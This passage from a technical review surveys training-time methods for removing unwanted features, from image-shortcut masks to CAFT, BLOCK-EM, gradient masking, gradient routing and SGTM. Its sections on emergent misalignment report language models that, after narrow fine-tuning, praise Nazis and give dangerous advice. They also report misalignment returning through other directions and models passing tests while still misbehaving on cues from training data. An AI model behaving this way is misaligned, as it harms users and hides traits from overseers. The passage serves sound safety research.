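TAP nearly matched the classifiers trained without tags, except for VGG-16 on knees. That classifier's error was 0.399 with informative tags and 0.587 with random ones, so it still relied on the tags to some extent. TAP also left some dependence when the researchers replaced the letters with a stripe whose brightness revealed the grade. DenseNet-121's error on knees was then 0.530 with informative stripes and 0.845 with random ones. On handwritten digits with a two-layer network, RRR was slightly more accurate than TAP (98.7% against 97.9%), so TAP's advantage is specific to deeper networks.

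TAP also adds little computation to training. ResNet-18 completed 36.7 training steps per second with TAP and 38.5 without any penalty, but only 12.5 with RRR and 7.3 with RBR, which both have to differentiate a gradient. Tuning EfficientNet-B0 on the knee data took 4 hours of processor time with TAP, 50 with RRR and 140 with RBR.

Tuning $\lambda$ requires more information than the masks provide. Its best value ranged from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-3}$ across the three pneumonia classifiers, so a developer can't copy it from one network to another. Zhang and colleagues chose it using validation images whose tags no longer matched the labels. For a shortcut that arose naturally, the developer would need real images in which the shortcut doesn't match the label, or would have to edit images to create that mismatch. The method also can't be used on a feature with no location to mark in the image,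 such as a patient's age.

Marking every image by hand is expensive, so the researchers also tried automatic masks. They trained a "teacher" network on a small set of untagged images, assumed that the pixels with the smallest input gradients in that network don't matter, and marked those pixels. A teacher trained on 1% of the pneumonia data had an F-score of only 0.668, but classifiers trained with its masks scored between 0.898 and 0.935 on images with swapped tags. With random masks, the scores ranged from 0.302 to 0.875.

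On the knee data, the same approach mostly failed. DenseNet-121's error was 0.776, compared with 0.623 with accurate masks, VGG-16 kept relying on the tags, and ResNet-18 trained poorly. Marking more pixels covered more of the tag but worsened the results, with DenseNet-121's error reaching 1.058 at the highest marking threshold.

### Projecting directions out during fine-tuning

With language models, there is rarely a region for an annotator to mark, but developers can look for unwanted directions in the activations. Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning (CAFT) deletes such directions while a trained model learns a new task. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to find them. One is to fine-tune the model normally, subtract the original model's activations from the new ones, and use principal component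 analysis (PCA) to find the directions along which these differences vary most. The other is to use SAE latents. In both cases, a person reads the texts that score highest on each direction and picks out the unwanted directions.

The developer then fine-tunes the original model with those directions projected out. If the columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions of length one that span the unwanted subspace, each edited layer passes on

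$$a' = a - V V^{\top} a .$$

The toy example at the start of this section applies this formula to a single direction. The backward pass contains the same projection:

$$\nabla_{a} \mathcal{L} = (I - V V^{\top})\, \nabla_{a'} \mathcal{L} .$$

Later layers therefore receive nothing along the unwanted directions, and earlier layers receive no gradient through this point that would train them to write along those directions. After training, the developer removes the projection and runs the model normally.

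The researchers tested this on multiple-choice tasks with a spurious cue in every training example. In one task, the model has to complete a sentence with the pronoun that fits grammatically, but during training a stereotype about the person's profession always gives the same answer. In the other, each prompt contains two questions with two sets of answers, and the model should ignore one of them. The test data reverse the cue, so a model that relies on it scores close to 0%.

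CAFT raised accuracy from near 0% to near 100% in some cases, and it worked better with SAE latents than with PCA. In an earlier workshop version, *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation*, Casademunt (2025) reports success in 10 of 16 combinations of questions. In one failure, the method couldn't separate a question about subject-verb agreement from one about pronouns, because the researchers couldn't find separate features for such similar concepts.

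As in the SHIFT experiment on biographies, no training example contradicts the cue, so people had to supply the missing information by interpreting the features.

### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment occurs when a language model learns bad behaviour in one narrow area and then behaves badly in unrelated ones. According to *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Betley and colleagues discovered it by training a model to write insecure code in response to programming requests. The model then praised Nazis and gave false answers to factual questions and dangerous medical advice. In a control experiment, they presented the same kind of code as material for a security course, and most of the broader misbehaviour disappeared.

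This resembles a shortcut, because a general tendency to cause harm predicts the insecure code in the training data, much as gender predicts profession in the biased biographies. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) cites evidence that models learn the general solution more easily than the narrow one.

kh4dien and colleagues fine-tuned two models on insecure code and projected out directions that responded to text about crime, violence or secrets. With directions from PCA, misaligned answers became 18 times rarer in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and 6 times rarer in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. Both could still write insecure code, which was the task they were supposed to learn. SAE latents helped less here. The abstract of the 2026 conference paper, *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, gives the overall reduction as tenfold.

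The researchers also checked whether CAFT works only by making the model learn less. Models trained on fewer examples were more misaligned than CAFT models that wrote equally insecure code. Removing random directions, or the highest-ranked directions without human selection, reduced misalignment less than removing the directions people had selected.

An independent experiment with a similar projection had a more drastic effect. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for the unwanted directions in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the model on the same answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the same speaker as careful. The differences in activations between the two runs defined the directions to remove.

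Projecting these directions out of the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing the same number of random directions had no effect, nor did applying the projection to the weight gradients instead. However, the activation projection also removed the narrow behaviour that the fine-tuning was supposed to teach. Nadaf's result is strong evidence that these directions matter for misalignment, but it doesn't show that a developer can remove them without losing the intended behaviour.

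Nadaf also tried three edits to the weights after fine-tuning, but none removed the model's tendency towards misalignment. This supports intervening during training, though the evidence comes from a single model.

### BLOCK-EM

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, penalise changes in a few SAE latents instead of deleting directions. They first fine-tune a model normally on bad advice to obtain a misaligned copy, then choose latents in three stages:

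1. On 44 test prompts, find the 250 latents whose average activation rose most during fine-tuning and the 250 whose activation fell most.
2. Push each latent in the original model in the direction it moved during fine-tuning, and in the misaligned copy in the opposite direction. Keep the latents that best create misalignment in the first case and repair it in the second.
3. Repeat these tests at many strengths, discard strengths that make more than 10% of answers incoherent, and keep the 20 latents with the largest effects.

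They then fine-tune the original model again with an extra loss. Let $K^+$ contain the chosen latents that rose and $K^-$ those that fell. For each token of the training answers, the penalty compares a latent's activation $z_k$ with its activation $z_k^{\text{base}}$ in a frozen copy of the original model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{block}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[ \sum_{k \in K^+} \max(0,\, z_k - z_k^{\text{base}})^2 + \sum_{k \in K^-} \max(0,\, z_k^{\text{base}} - z_k)^2 \Big] .$$

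If a latent in $K^+$ has an activation of 1.0 in the original model, raising it to 1.5 adds a penalty of 0.25, while lowering it to 0.5 adds none. The penalty doesn't make activations sparse, because a latent that was active before fine-tuning can stay active without being penalised.

Squaring also makes the penalty weak against small changes. If raising the latent lowers the task loss by $g$ per unit, the task loss plus the penalty is lowest when the latent is $g/(2\lambda)$ above its original activation. With $g = 2$ and $\lambda = 1{,}000$, this excess is 0.001. Increasing $\lambda$ shrinks the excess but never eliminates it, whereas an L1 penalty would eliminate it once $\lambda$ exceeded $g$.

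The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and an SAE with about 131,000 latents at layer 20 of 32. After ordinary fine-tuning on bad financial advice, 40% of the model's answers to 29 held-out prompts were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original model. With $\lambda = 10^3$, the rate was 21%, with hardly any incoherent answers. With $\lambda = 10^5$, it was 2.8%, but 12% of answers were incoherent. Freezing the layers above layer 20 gave a better result, reducing misalignment from 38% to 3% with little extra incoherence.

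The latents found with financial advice also worked for fine-tuning in six domains. At $\lambda = 13{,}000$, misalignment fell by 93% relative to ordinary fine-tuning, and the highest reductions were about 95%. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the narrow task fell by 4.1% in relative terms. A variant with 42 latents did better and improved performance on the narrow task, but the paper's figures for it are inconsistent. Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated the whole procedure on two other small models and again found large reductions in misalignment.

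Control experiments support the choice of latents. Penalising 20 random latents had no effect, and penalising the 20 whose activations had changed most helped only partially. Randomly swapping latents between $K^+$ and $K^-$ made the method considerably less effective. When the researchers varied the number of penalised latents, misalignment dropped sharply at about 13. The three latents added just before the drop had little effect by themselves, so the method seems to depend on penalising enough of the mechanism at once.

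BLOCK-EM preserved more of the narrow task than four alternatives did for the same reduction in misalignment. One alternative, KL regularisation, penalises the model for output probabilities that differ from the original model's. The comparison did not include CAFT.

These experiments define success unusually, because the "task" is to keep giving bad advice in one domain. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) argue that such tests favour any method that stops a model from generalising, although developers usually want the useful part of the training to generalise. BLOCK-EM outperformed KL regularisation, which also limits generalisation, so this advantage doesn't explain all of its success. But its experiments don't show whether a useful skill would still generalise to new situations.

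### How misalignment returns

BLOCK-EM's main results come from a single pass through the training data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu continued training, misalignment gradually returned, even with strong penalties. After two passes with $\lambda = 3{,}000$, about 32% of answers were misaligned. The penalty stayed close to zero throughout, so the model was producing the same behaviour without reactivating the chosen latents.

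The latents might have come to represent different features as the model's weights changed. Ustaomeroglu and Qu consider this unlikely because the SAE still reconstructed layer 20's activations well. Good reconstruction is weak evidence, since it doesn't guarantee that each latent still represents the same feature.

The penalty doesn't constrain the layers above layer 20, so they might have learned to produce misaligned answers from harmless activations. But misalignment also returned when the researchers froze those layers, so it can return without changes to them.

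To locate the problem more precisely, the researchers copied activations from the original model into the misaligned one as it generated text. Replacing only layer 20's activations for each new token reduced misalignment to 0%, with no incoherent answers and 2% refusals. The layers above layer 20 still came from the misaligned model, but they didn't produce misaligned answers from the original model's activations.

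The remaining explanation is that the model had learned to use other directions in layer 20, or in the layers that feed it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated their search on the retrained model and found 20 latents that could still steer it towards or away from misalignment. Using one of these latents to create and to repair misalignment changed the misalignment rates by a combined 14 percentage points on average, compared with 24 points for the original latents, so the original set had included the strongest directions but not all of them.

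Adding newly discovered latents to the penalty, for a total of 100, kept misalignment lower throughout extended training, but this is only a partial remedy. Larger sets of latents tended to reduce performance on the narrow task, and combining many latents with a strong penalty could destabilise training. Applying the penalty at the final layer was much less effective than applying it at layer 20. Ustaomeroglu and Qu suggest constraining several layers or changing the penalty's strength during training, but leave both to future work.

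Stopping training early may be simpler than penalising or removing features. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models learn the narrow task before they become broadly misaligned. In most cases, stopping at an earlier checkpoint avoided the misalignment and kept over 90% of task performance. The paper found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, both from families with more than 200 billion parameters. Ustaomeroglu and Qu produced a misalignment rate of 40% in a model with 8 billion parameters, so how often misalignment appears probably depends heavily on the training data and the test questions.

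### Choosing between removal and a penalty

Removal is a hard intervention, like setting a latent to zero, while a penalty is a soft one that the task loss can outweigh.

| | TAP | CAFT | BLOCK-EM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on the feature | Pushes activations in marked regions towards zero | Sets chosen directions to zero | Discourages chosen latents from moving in a harmful direction |
| What the developer needs | A mask for each image | Directions that a person can interpret | A misaligned copy of the model, an SAE and test prompts |
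| What the developer tunes | $\lambda$ | Which directions and layers to edit | $\lambda$ and the number of latents |

CAFT guarantees that the chosen directions carry no information past the edited layers during training, even if they would be useful for the task. The guarantee ends when the developer removes the projection, because the original model could already write to those directions and may do so again. The developer hopes that the new behaviour doesn't depend on them. A penalty guarantees less during training, but it trains the same network that people will later use, with no projection to remove.

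A penalty is easier to adjust than removal because a developer can try several values of $\lambda$ and choose an acceptable balance, as BLOCK-EM's results for financial advice show. Projecting out a direction removes it entirely, so the main way to weaken the intervention is to remove fewer directions or edit fewer layers. Removal can also destroy wanted behaviour that shares those directions, which may have happened in Nadaf's experiment. Nadaf, kh4dien and colleagues, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu used different models and test questions, so their results don't show which approach harms wanted behaviour less.

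Both approaches share the weakness that BLOCK-EM exposed. kh4dien and colleagues warn that the chosen directions may be "leaky", meaning the model can still represent the unwanted concept in another way. The model could also learn a different unwanted behaviour that nobody thought to block.

Other methods instead supply the unwanted feature during training. If the model already shows the trait, learning it in the permanent weights does little to reduce the training loss. Preventative steering adds the trait's direction to the activations, and inoculation prompting adds instructions for the bad behaviour to the training prompts. Riché and colleagues train an inoculation adapter, a small set of additional weights, on examples of the unwanted trait. They keep it attached and fixed while they train a second adapter on the task, then discard the inoculation adapter.

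They compared these methods with their own implementation of CAFT in nine experiments. In one, the training data contained dangerous advice about extreme sports in French, and the model was supposed to learn to answer in French without becoming misaligned. On average, CAFT balanced keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one less well than the inoculation adapters did. The confidence intervals were wide and the results varied considerably between experiments, so this ranking is uncertain. The comparison did not include BLOCK-EM.

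Suppression during training can also hide a trait instead of preventing it. *Conditional misalignment* reports that models can pass standard tests after common interventions, including inoculation prompting, but become misaligned again when a question contains cues from the training data. BLOCK-EM's held-out prompts don't depend on the training domain, so its low misalignment rates don't rule this out.

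When developers have suitable data, changing the training set may work better than constraining activations. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, 2025) compared five defences, including preventative steering and a penalty on the distance between the new and original activations. Mixing ordinary instruction-following examples into the training data worked best overall, when the examples were chosen because an aligned model and a misaligned one assigned them very different probabilities. kh4dien and colleagues likewise expect examples of good behaviour to work better than CAFT against emergent misalignment, and recommend CAFT when developers can't obtain such examples.

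## Masking and thresholding gradients

The methods in the previous section change the loss or the activations during training. A developer can instead edit the gradients, which determine what the network learns from each example. Zeroing an activation stops the network from using the feature on that input, whereas zeroing a gradient leaves the feature usable but keeps the network from learning to rely on it more because of that input.

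### One update step

Suppose a classifier takes a weighted sum of two activations, one for water (weight 0.4) and one for webbed feet (weight 0.2). For a photograph of a waterbird on water, both activations are 1, so the classifier predicts 0.6, but the correct value is 1. With the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(\text{prediction} - 1)^2$, the gradient for each weight is the error, −0.4, multiplied by the weight's activation. The table shows one step at a learning rate of 0.5.

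| | Prediction | Gradient | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step | 0.6 | (−0.4, −0.4) | (0.6, 0.4) |
| Water activation set to zero | 0.2 | (0, −0.8) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| Water gradient set to zero | 0.6 | (0, −0.4) | (0.4, 0.4) |

Both edits stop the water weight from growing, but the weight for webbed feet grows twice as much when the activation is set to zero. When only the gradient is masked, the water still contributes 0.4 to the prediction, which leaves a smaller error. If training continued on this photograph, the weight for webbed feet would reach 1.0 with the activation set to zero, but only 0.6 with the gradient masked.

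A gradient mask also leaves the existing weight on the water feature in place, so the classifier still gives a landbird on water a score of 0.4. Masking is therefore most useful from the start of training, before the network has learned the unwanted feature.

### Thresholds on gradient size

The simplest gradient mask keeps large entries and sets small ones to zero. Engineers developed it to reduce communication and computation. When several processors train one model together, they must exchange gradients after every step, and a list that is mostly zeros takes less time to send.

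*Sparse Communication for Distributed Gradient Descent* (Aji and Heafield, 2017) set the smallest 99% of gradient entries to zero. This made training up to 49% faster on handwritten digits and 22% faster on translation, without harming the final results. *meProp* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2017) saved computation by keeping only the k largest gradient entries in the backward pass. It updated only 1% to 4% of the weights in each pass, and accuracy improved slightly.

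Neither experiment tested whether the threshold removed a shortcut, and it probably wouldn't. Suppose a classifier's weights for water and webbed feet both start at zero, and it is trained on a batch of waterbird photographs. Water is visible in 95% of them and webbed feet in 30%, so the average gradients are −0.95 and −0.30. With a cut-off of 0.5, a hard threshold gives (−0.95, 0) and a soft one gives (−0.45, 0), so in both cases the classifier learns only the shortcut, water.

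Aji and Heafield's method also saves the entries it drops and adds them to the next gradient. If the gradient for webbed feet stays at −0.30, the saved total reaches −0.60 at the second step and passes the cut-off. Saving the dropped entries helps preserve accuracy, but the threshold then delays learning a feature instead of preventing it.

Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues (2020), in *Learning explanations that are hard to vary*, provide evidence that shortcuts can dominate the gradient. They built an artificial dataset with several easy shortcuts and one reliable pattern that was hard to learn, then scrambled one or the other to measure how much each contributed to the gradient of an untrained network. The reliable pattern was present in the average gradient, with a correlation of about 0.4, but the shortcuts' larger signal dominated it. A magnitude threshold would tend to increase this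 imbalance.

### Masks based on agreement

Parascandolo and colleagues propose selecting gradient entries by sign instead of size. They divide the training data into environments, such as photographs from different places, and compute a gradient for each. A reliable feature should give a weight's gradient the same sign in every environment, while a shortcut may give it different signs. Ordinary training averages the gradients, which hides this disagreement.

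Their AND-mask keeps an entry of the average gradient only if enough environments agree on its sign. With $d$ environments, where $g_{e,j}$ is the gradient for weight $j$ in environment $e$, the mask is

$$m_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \big|\sum_e \mathrm{sign}(g_{e,j})\big| \ge \tau d \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The threshold $\tau$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\tau = 0.8$, nine out of ten environments have to agree. At $\tau = 0$, the mask keeps everything and training proceeds as usual.

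This is a hard threshold, but on agreement instead of size. Shahtalebi, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2021), in *SAND-mask*, replace it with a graded rule:

$$m_j = \max\!\Big(0,\; \tanh\!\Big[\frac{1}{\sigma_j^2}\Big(\Big|\frac{1}{d}\sum_e \mathrm{sign}(g_{e,j})\Big| - \tau\Big)\Big]\Big).$$

Here $\sigma_j^2$ is the variance of the gradients across environments divided by the square of their average. The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1, so the mask is close to 1 only if the gradients agree in both sign and size. Entries below the agreement threshold still become exactly zero.

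The table shows both masks applied to three weights, with four environments and $\tau = 0.8$. In the fourth environment, most waterbirds are on land, and reeds are common in the photographs.

| Feature | Gradients in the four environments | Average | After AND-mask | After SAND-mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | −0.9, −0.8, −0.7, +0.6 | −0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Webbed feet | −0.1, −0.1, −0.2, −0.2 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.14 |
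| Reeds | −0.1, −0.1, −0.1, −0.9 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.04 |

Both masks remove the water's gradient, although it has the largest average. The reeds' gradients agree in sign but come mostly from one environment. The AND-mask passes their full average, while the SAND-mask reduces it by 85%.

Neither mask would remove the water feature if all four environments had the usual association between waterbirds and water. Parascandolo and colleagues show that one can sometimes treat every example as its own environment, but this wouldn't help with Waterbirds. If 95% of the waterbird photographs push the water weight in the same direction, they exceed the 90% agreement required at $\tau = 0.8$. The developer needs environments in which the shortcut changes, and has to know something about what the shortcut might be to choose them.

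In the artificial dataset, the shortcuts differed between environments, and the test data contained random shortcuts. Only the AND-mask reached perfect test accuracy, in a comparison that included dropout, L1 and L2 penalties, and two other methods that use environment labels. The mask worked most reliably when combined with an L1 or L2 penalty, which helped suppress units that happened to respond to the shortcuts before training. This fits the two-weight example, where a gradient mask alone leaves the initial water weight in place.

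The researchers also trained a residual network on CIFAR-10 with random labels, treating each image as an environment. The ordinary network memorised the labels, but the network trained with the AND-mask did not. With correct labels, both networks learned and generalised to new images. The mask therefore blocked gradients specific to single images while keeping those for patterns that images share.

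### Weaknesses of the hard mask

Strict agreement becomes unlikely as the number of environments grows. If the signs were random, all $d$ environments would agree with probability $2/2^d$, or about 1 in 33,000 for 16 environments. This is the intended effect for random gradients. Parascandolo and colleagues prove that the expected squared size of the masked gradient falls exponentially with the number of environments, while that of the average gradient falls only as $1/d$.

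The drawback is that weights can stop learning in regions where the environments disagree, which Shahtalebi and colleagues call dead zones. The network can escape them through momentum, a standard part of training that adds a share of earlier updates to each new one. Shahtalebi and colleagues found that the AND-mask's accuracy on the artificial data depended heavily on momentum and varied with the random initial weights. Accuracy also fell when they added noise, because noise can flip the sign of a tiny gradient and block the whole entry.

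With momentum, a weight can keep changing even when its gradient is zero. If the previous update was −0.10 and momentum keeps 90% of it, the next update is −0.09, although the mask zeroes the new gradient. To keep the weight fixed, a developer has to mask the final update, not only the gradient.

### Muting features with large gradients

Representation Self-Challenging (RSC) uses gradients to choose which activations to zero, so it is an activation mask and not a gradient mask. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Challenging Improves Cross-Domain Generalization*, introduced it to stop image classifiers from relying on a few dominant features. Each training step works as follows:

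1. Compute the gradient of the correct class's score with respect to the activations of the last convolutional layer.
2. Set the activations with the largest gradients to zero.
3. Make a new prediction from the remaining activations, and use its loss to update the whole network.

Suppose the gradients of the "waterbird" score are 0.9 for water, 0.4 for webbed feet and 0.2 for the beak. Muting the top third removes the water, so the classifier has to learn from the feet and the beak. If the beak has the largest gradient in the next photograph, it is muted instead. The method doesn't need labels for the unwanted feature, but it can't distinguish a shortcut from a useful feature.

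RSC encourages the classifier to use more features but doesn't guarantee that it ignores any particular one, because the finished classifier uses all its activations, including any that carry a shortcut.

Huang and colleagues tested RSC on PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They trained a ResNet-18 on three of these styles and tested it on the fourth. The table shows average accuracy over the four possible test styles.

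| Activations muted during training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 79.9% |
| Random | 81.2% |
| Largest activations | 82.9% |
| Largest gradients | 85.2% |

Selecting features by gradient worked better than selecting them by activation, which fits the earlier point that the output doesn't necessarily depend most on the strongest features. The largest gain was on sketches, where accuracy rose from 70.6% to 80.9%, perhaps because sketches lack the colours that a classifier can use elsewhere. Accuracy on photographs fell slightly, from 96.3% to 96.0%. In the best setting, the researchers muted a third of the features in about a third of each batch. Muting more features reduced accuracy because too little information remained.

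### What later tests found

Later comparisons were much less favourable. Shahtalebi and colleagues tested the SAND-mask on DomainBed, a collection of datasets for testing models in unfamiliar environments, and on Spirals, the artificial data from the AND-mask experiments. Each cell below gives the accuracy of models tuned on data from the training environments, followed by the accuracy of models tuned on data from the test environment, which a developer wouldn't normally have. In Colored MNIST, the link between a digit's colour and its label changes between environments.

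| Method | Spirals | Colored MNIST | Average of seven DomainBed datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 45.8% / 94.2% | 51.5% / 57.8% | 66.6% / 68.7% |
| AND-mask | 88.0% / 97.3% | 51.3% / 58.6% | 65.5% / 67.5% |
| SAND-mask | 49.2% / 91.1% | 51.8% / 62.3% | 64.6% / 67.2% |
| RSC | not tested | 51.7% / 58.5% | 66.1% / 68.2% |

The hard mask was far better on Spirals. The graded mask was 3.7 points better on Colored MNIST, but only with tuning on the test environment. The paper's discussion gives this gap as 15%, which doesn't match its table. On average, ordinary training beat all three methods, so neither the hard nor the graded mask is a reliable improvement.

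*OoD-Bench* (2021) retested the AND-mask and RSC independently. It distinguishes datasets such as PACS, where the test images contain new features, from datasets where the link between features and labels changes. The second kind includes datasets with spurious correlations.

| Method | Colored MNIST | CelebA | NICO | PACS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 29.9% | 87.2% | 72.1% | 81.5% |
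| AND-mask | 27.2% | 86.2% | 71.2% | 79.5% |
| RSC | 28.6% | 85.9% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

The AND-mask did slightly worse than ordinary training on all four datasets. RSC beat ordinary training on PACS, but by 1.3 points instead of the 5.2 that Huang and colleagues reported with the same type of network. On the datasets with spurious correlations, RSC did better than ordinary training on NICO, a set of animal and vehicle photographs, but worse on the other two. These retests show that success on an artificial shortcut doesn't carry over reliably to realistic images.

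The idea has continued in language models. Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, create their own environments by having a language model rewrite each reasoning problem in terms of mathematics, medicine, law and science. The logical structure stays the same, so gradients that differ between versions probably reflect the subject and not the reasoning. They multiply each entry of the average gradient by

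$$M_j = e^{-\tau V_j},$$

where $V_j$ is the variance of the gradients across the four versions. On one benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 79.4% accuracy, compared with 65.1% for ordinary fine-tuning and 73.2% for the best alternative. Training took twice as long per pass.

This mask is softer than the SAND-mask because it never reaches zero. It also depends on the scale of the gradients. The water gradients in the earlier table have a variance of 0.37, so at the paper's setting of $\tau = 0.5$, the mask would still pass 83% of their average. If all gradients were ten times smaller, it would pass 99.8%, although their relative spread across environments would be the same. The SAND-mask avoids this scale dependence by dividing the variance by the squared average.

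*Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) also provides some evidence for hard masks, which it uses to transfer the effects of fine-tuning from one model to another. A mask based only on matching signs consistently beat one that also required large values. This supports using signs instead of sizes, but the experiment didn't try to remove a feature.

### Gradient routing

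Agreement masks discard the gradients they block. Gradient routing instead directs the gradients from chosen data into one part of the network, which the developer later deletes. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, call the procedure Expand, Route, Ablate:

1. **Expand:** Add new units to some of the network's layers.
2. **Route:** Train the network from scratch on all the data. On chosen tokens of the unwanted text, reduce or block the updates to the original units in those layers, so that the new units do most of the learning.
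3. **Ablate:** Delete the new units, then briefly fine-tune the network on other data to repair the damage.

To block a gradient without changing the prediction, the developer replaces an activation $a$ with

$$m\,a + (1 - m)\,\mathrm{stop}(a),$$

where $\mathrm{stop}(a)$ has the same value as $a$ but passes no gradient back. The sum always equals $a$. With $m = 1$ the gradient passes normally, and with $m = 0$ it stops there. Values in between weaken it, so the developer can choose a hard or a soft mask.

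The researchers tested this on a language model with 28 million parameters trained on children's stories. They tried to remove its ability to predict stories that mention forests, trees or woodland, which made up 20% of the data. They mainly compared routing with data filtering, which trains a new model without the labelled stories. When every unwanted story had a label, filtering was the most robust to retraining. When some labels were missing, routing removed more of the ability than filtering did, both before and after retraining on 64 of the unwanted stories.

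Routing also made the model worse at predicting the other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of data routed. The table shows how much the loss increased in a 0.7-billion-parameter model when the researchers routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", into 80 units in each of the first eight layers.

| Text | After ablation | After repair and retraining on virology |
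|---|---|---|
| Virology and related biology | +1.69 | +0.18 |
| General educational text | +1.94 | +0.03 |

Ablation alone damaged general text more than virology. A selective effect on virology appeared only after 32 steps of fine-tuning on general text and a short retraining on two virology examples. That effect is modest, but it didn't come only from the 20 routed tokens, since the loss on virology was still 0.17 higher without them.

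### Absorption

Routing can beat filtering even though both use the same labels. Cloud and colleagues attribute this to absorption, in which what the network learns from similar unlabelled examples also ends up in the routed part. That part first learns a feature from labelled examples. The feature is then active on similar unlabelled examples and improves the network's predictions on them, which leaves less error for the rest of the network to learn from.

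Suppose two weights read the same unwanted feature, one in the routed part and one in the rest of the network. Labelled examples have already raised the routed weight to 0.8, while the other weight is still 0. An unlabelled example with a correct value of 1 then has an error of −0.2. Both weights receive the same gradient, so each rises by 0.1, to 0.9 and 0.1. Ablating the routed weight leaves 0.1 of the feature. If the labelled examples were filtered out instead, the unlabelled ones could eventually raise the other weight to 1.0.

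This requires the routed part to be active on unlabelled data. Cloud and colleagues also tested DEMix, which trains a separate module for each kind of text and runs only one module in each layer at a time. When labels were missing, ablating the module for unwanted text did not remove the ability, because the unlabelled stories had trained the other module.

Absorption can also extend to related words. In another model, the researchers routed only the token "California" to a single dimension of the residual stream. The tokens most aligned with that dimension then included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". This helps when the developer has labelled only a few examples of an unwanted subject, but it could also remove knowledge that the developer wants to keep.

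### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a stricter version, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They reserve some attention heads and neurons in every layer for the unwanted subject, then treat three kinds of data differently.

| Training data | Forward pass | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | Whole network | Reserved weights only |
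| Labelled as harmless | Reserved weights set to zero | All other weights |
| Unlabelled | Whole network | All weights |

After training, they set the reserved weights to zero. The second row prepares the network for this by making it practise without them.

The original method blocks gradients at the activations. This changes the gradients that reach earlier layers, and some weights outside the reserved part still learn from unwanted text. SGTM computes every gradient normally, then zeroes those from unwanted text for weights outside the reserved part. It removed more of the model's knowledge of the unwanted subject than the original method did, and it did less damage to the rest of the model's knowledge.

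In the first experiment, the researchers trained a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons in each layer, and deliberately left some of the Spanish unlabelled. At every labelling error rate above zero, SGTM removed more Spanish than filtering did.

To measure leakage, they estimated how much Spanish an ordinary model would need to see to predict Spanish as well as the SGTM model, then divided that by the amount of unlabelled Spanish the SGTM model saw. With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the SGTM model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000, a leakage of about 0.7%. Filtering has a leakage of 100% by definition. SGTM's leakage stayed at or below 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and fell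 as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

The researchers also checked absorption directly by measuring gradients without any masks. Spanish text changed the reserved weights much more, relative to their size, than English text did. The other weights received gradients of similar size from both languages, so the separation was incomplete. Gradient size also doesn't show what a weight learns, and the researchers suggest gradient direction matters too.

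The second experiment used more realistic labels, which came from Wikipedia's own topic classifier. The researchers trained a 254-million-parameter model on 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removes biology articles, and a strict one, which also removes medicine, chemistry and environmental topics. At any level of general ability, SGTM produced a higher loss on biology than either filter. It also preserved more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter.

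To test whether the knowledge was really gone, they fine-tuned each model on an equal mix of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as an unfiltered model.

| Method | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

SGTM resisted relearning seven times as long as RMU, the unlearning method that fine-tunes a trained model's weights, but it was no better than strict filtering. Some of its resistance may come from being a slightly weaker model. When the researchers started from less-trained filtered models with the same general ability as SGTM, the later part of SGTM's relearning closely matched that of the weak filter.

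### Costs and the step from knowledge to shortcuts

On Wikipedia, SGTM needed about 5% or 6% more computation than ordinary training to reach the same general performance. The extra computation was greater in the bilingual experiment, where SGTM's final performance on English roughly matched that of a model trained on 99% filtered data when that model was 80% of the way through training. Filtering improves general performance for a fixed amount of computation, because the model trains on harmless text in the steps that the removed text would have used.

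Shilov and colleagues measured only loss, because their models were too small for meaningful tests of hazardous knowledge. A user can also supply the missing information in a prompt, and they expect SGTM to be as vulnerable to this as filtering is.

Some developers may prefer to keep the routed part for trusted users. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) adds small modules for restricted subjects beside a large core module, so a developer can switch each subject on or off. Training sometimes activates these modules at random, but doing so too often makes the core worse. This approach therefore also has to balance separation against general performance.

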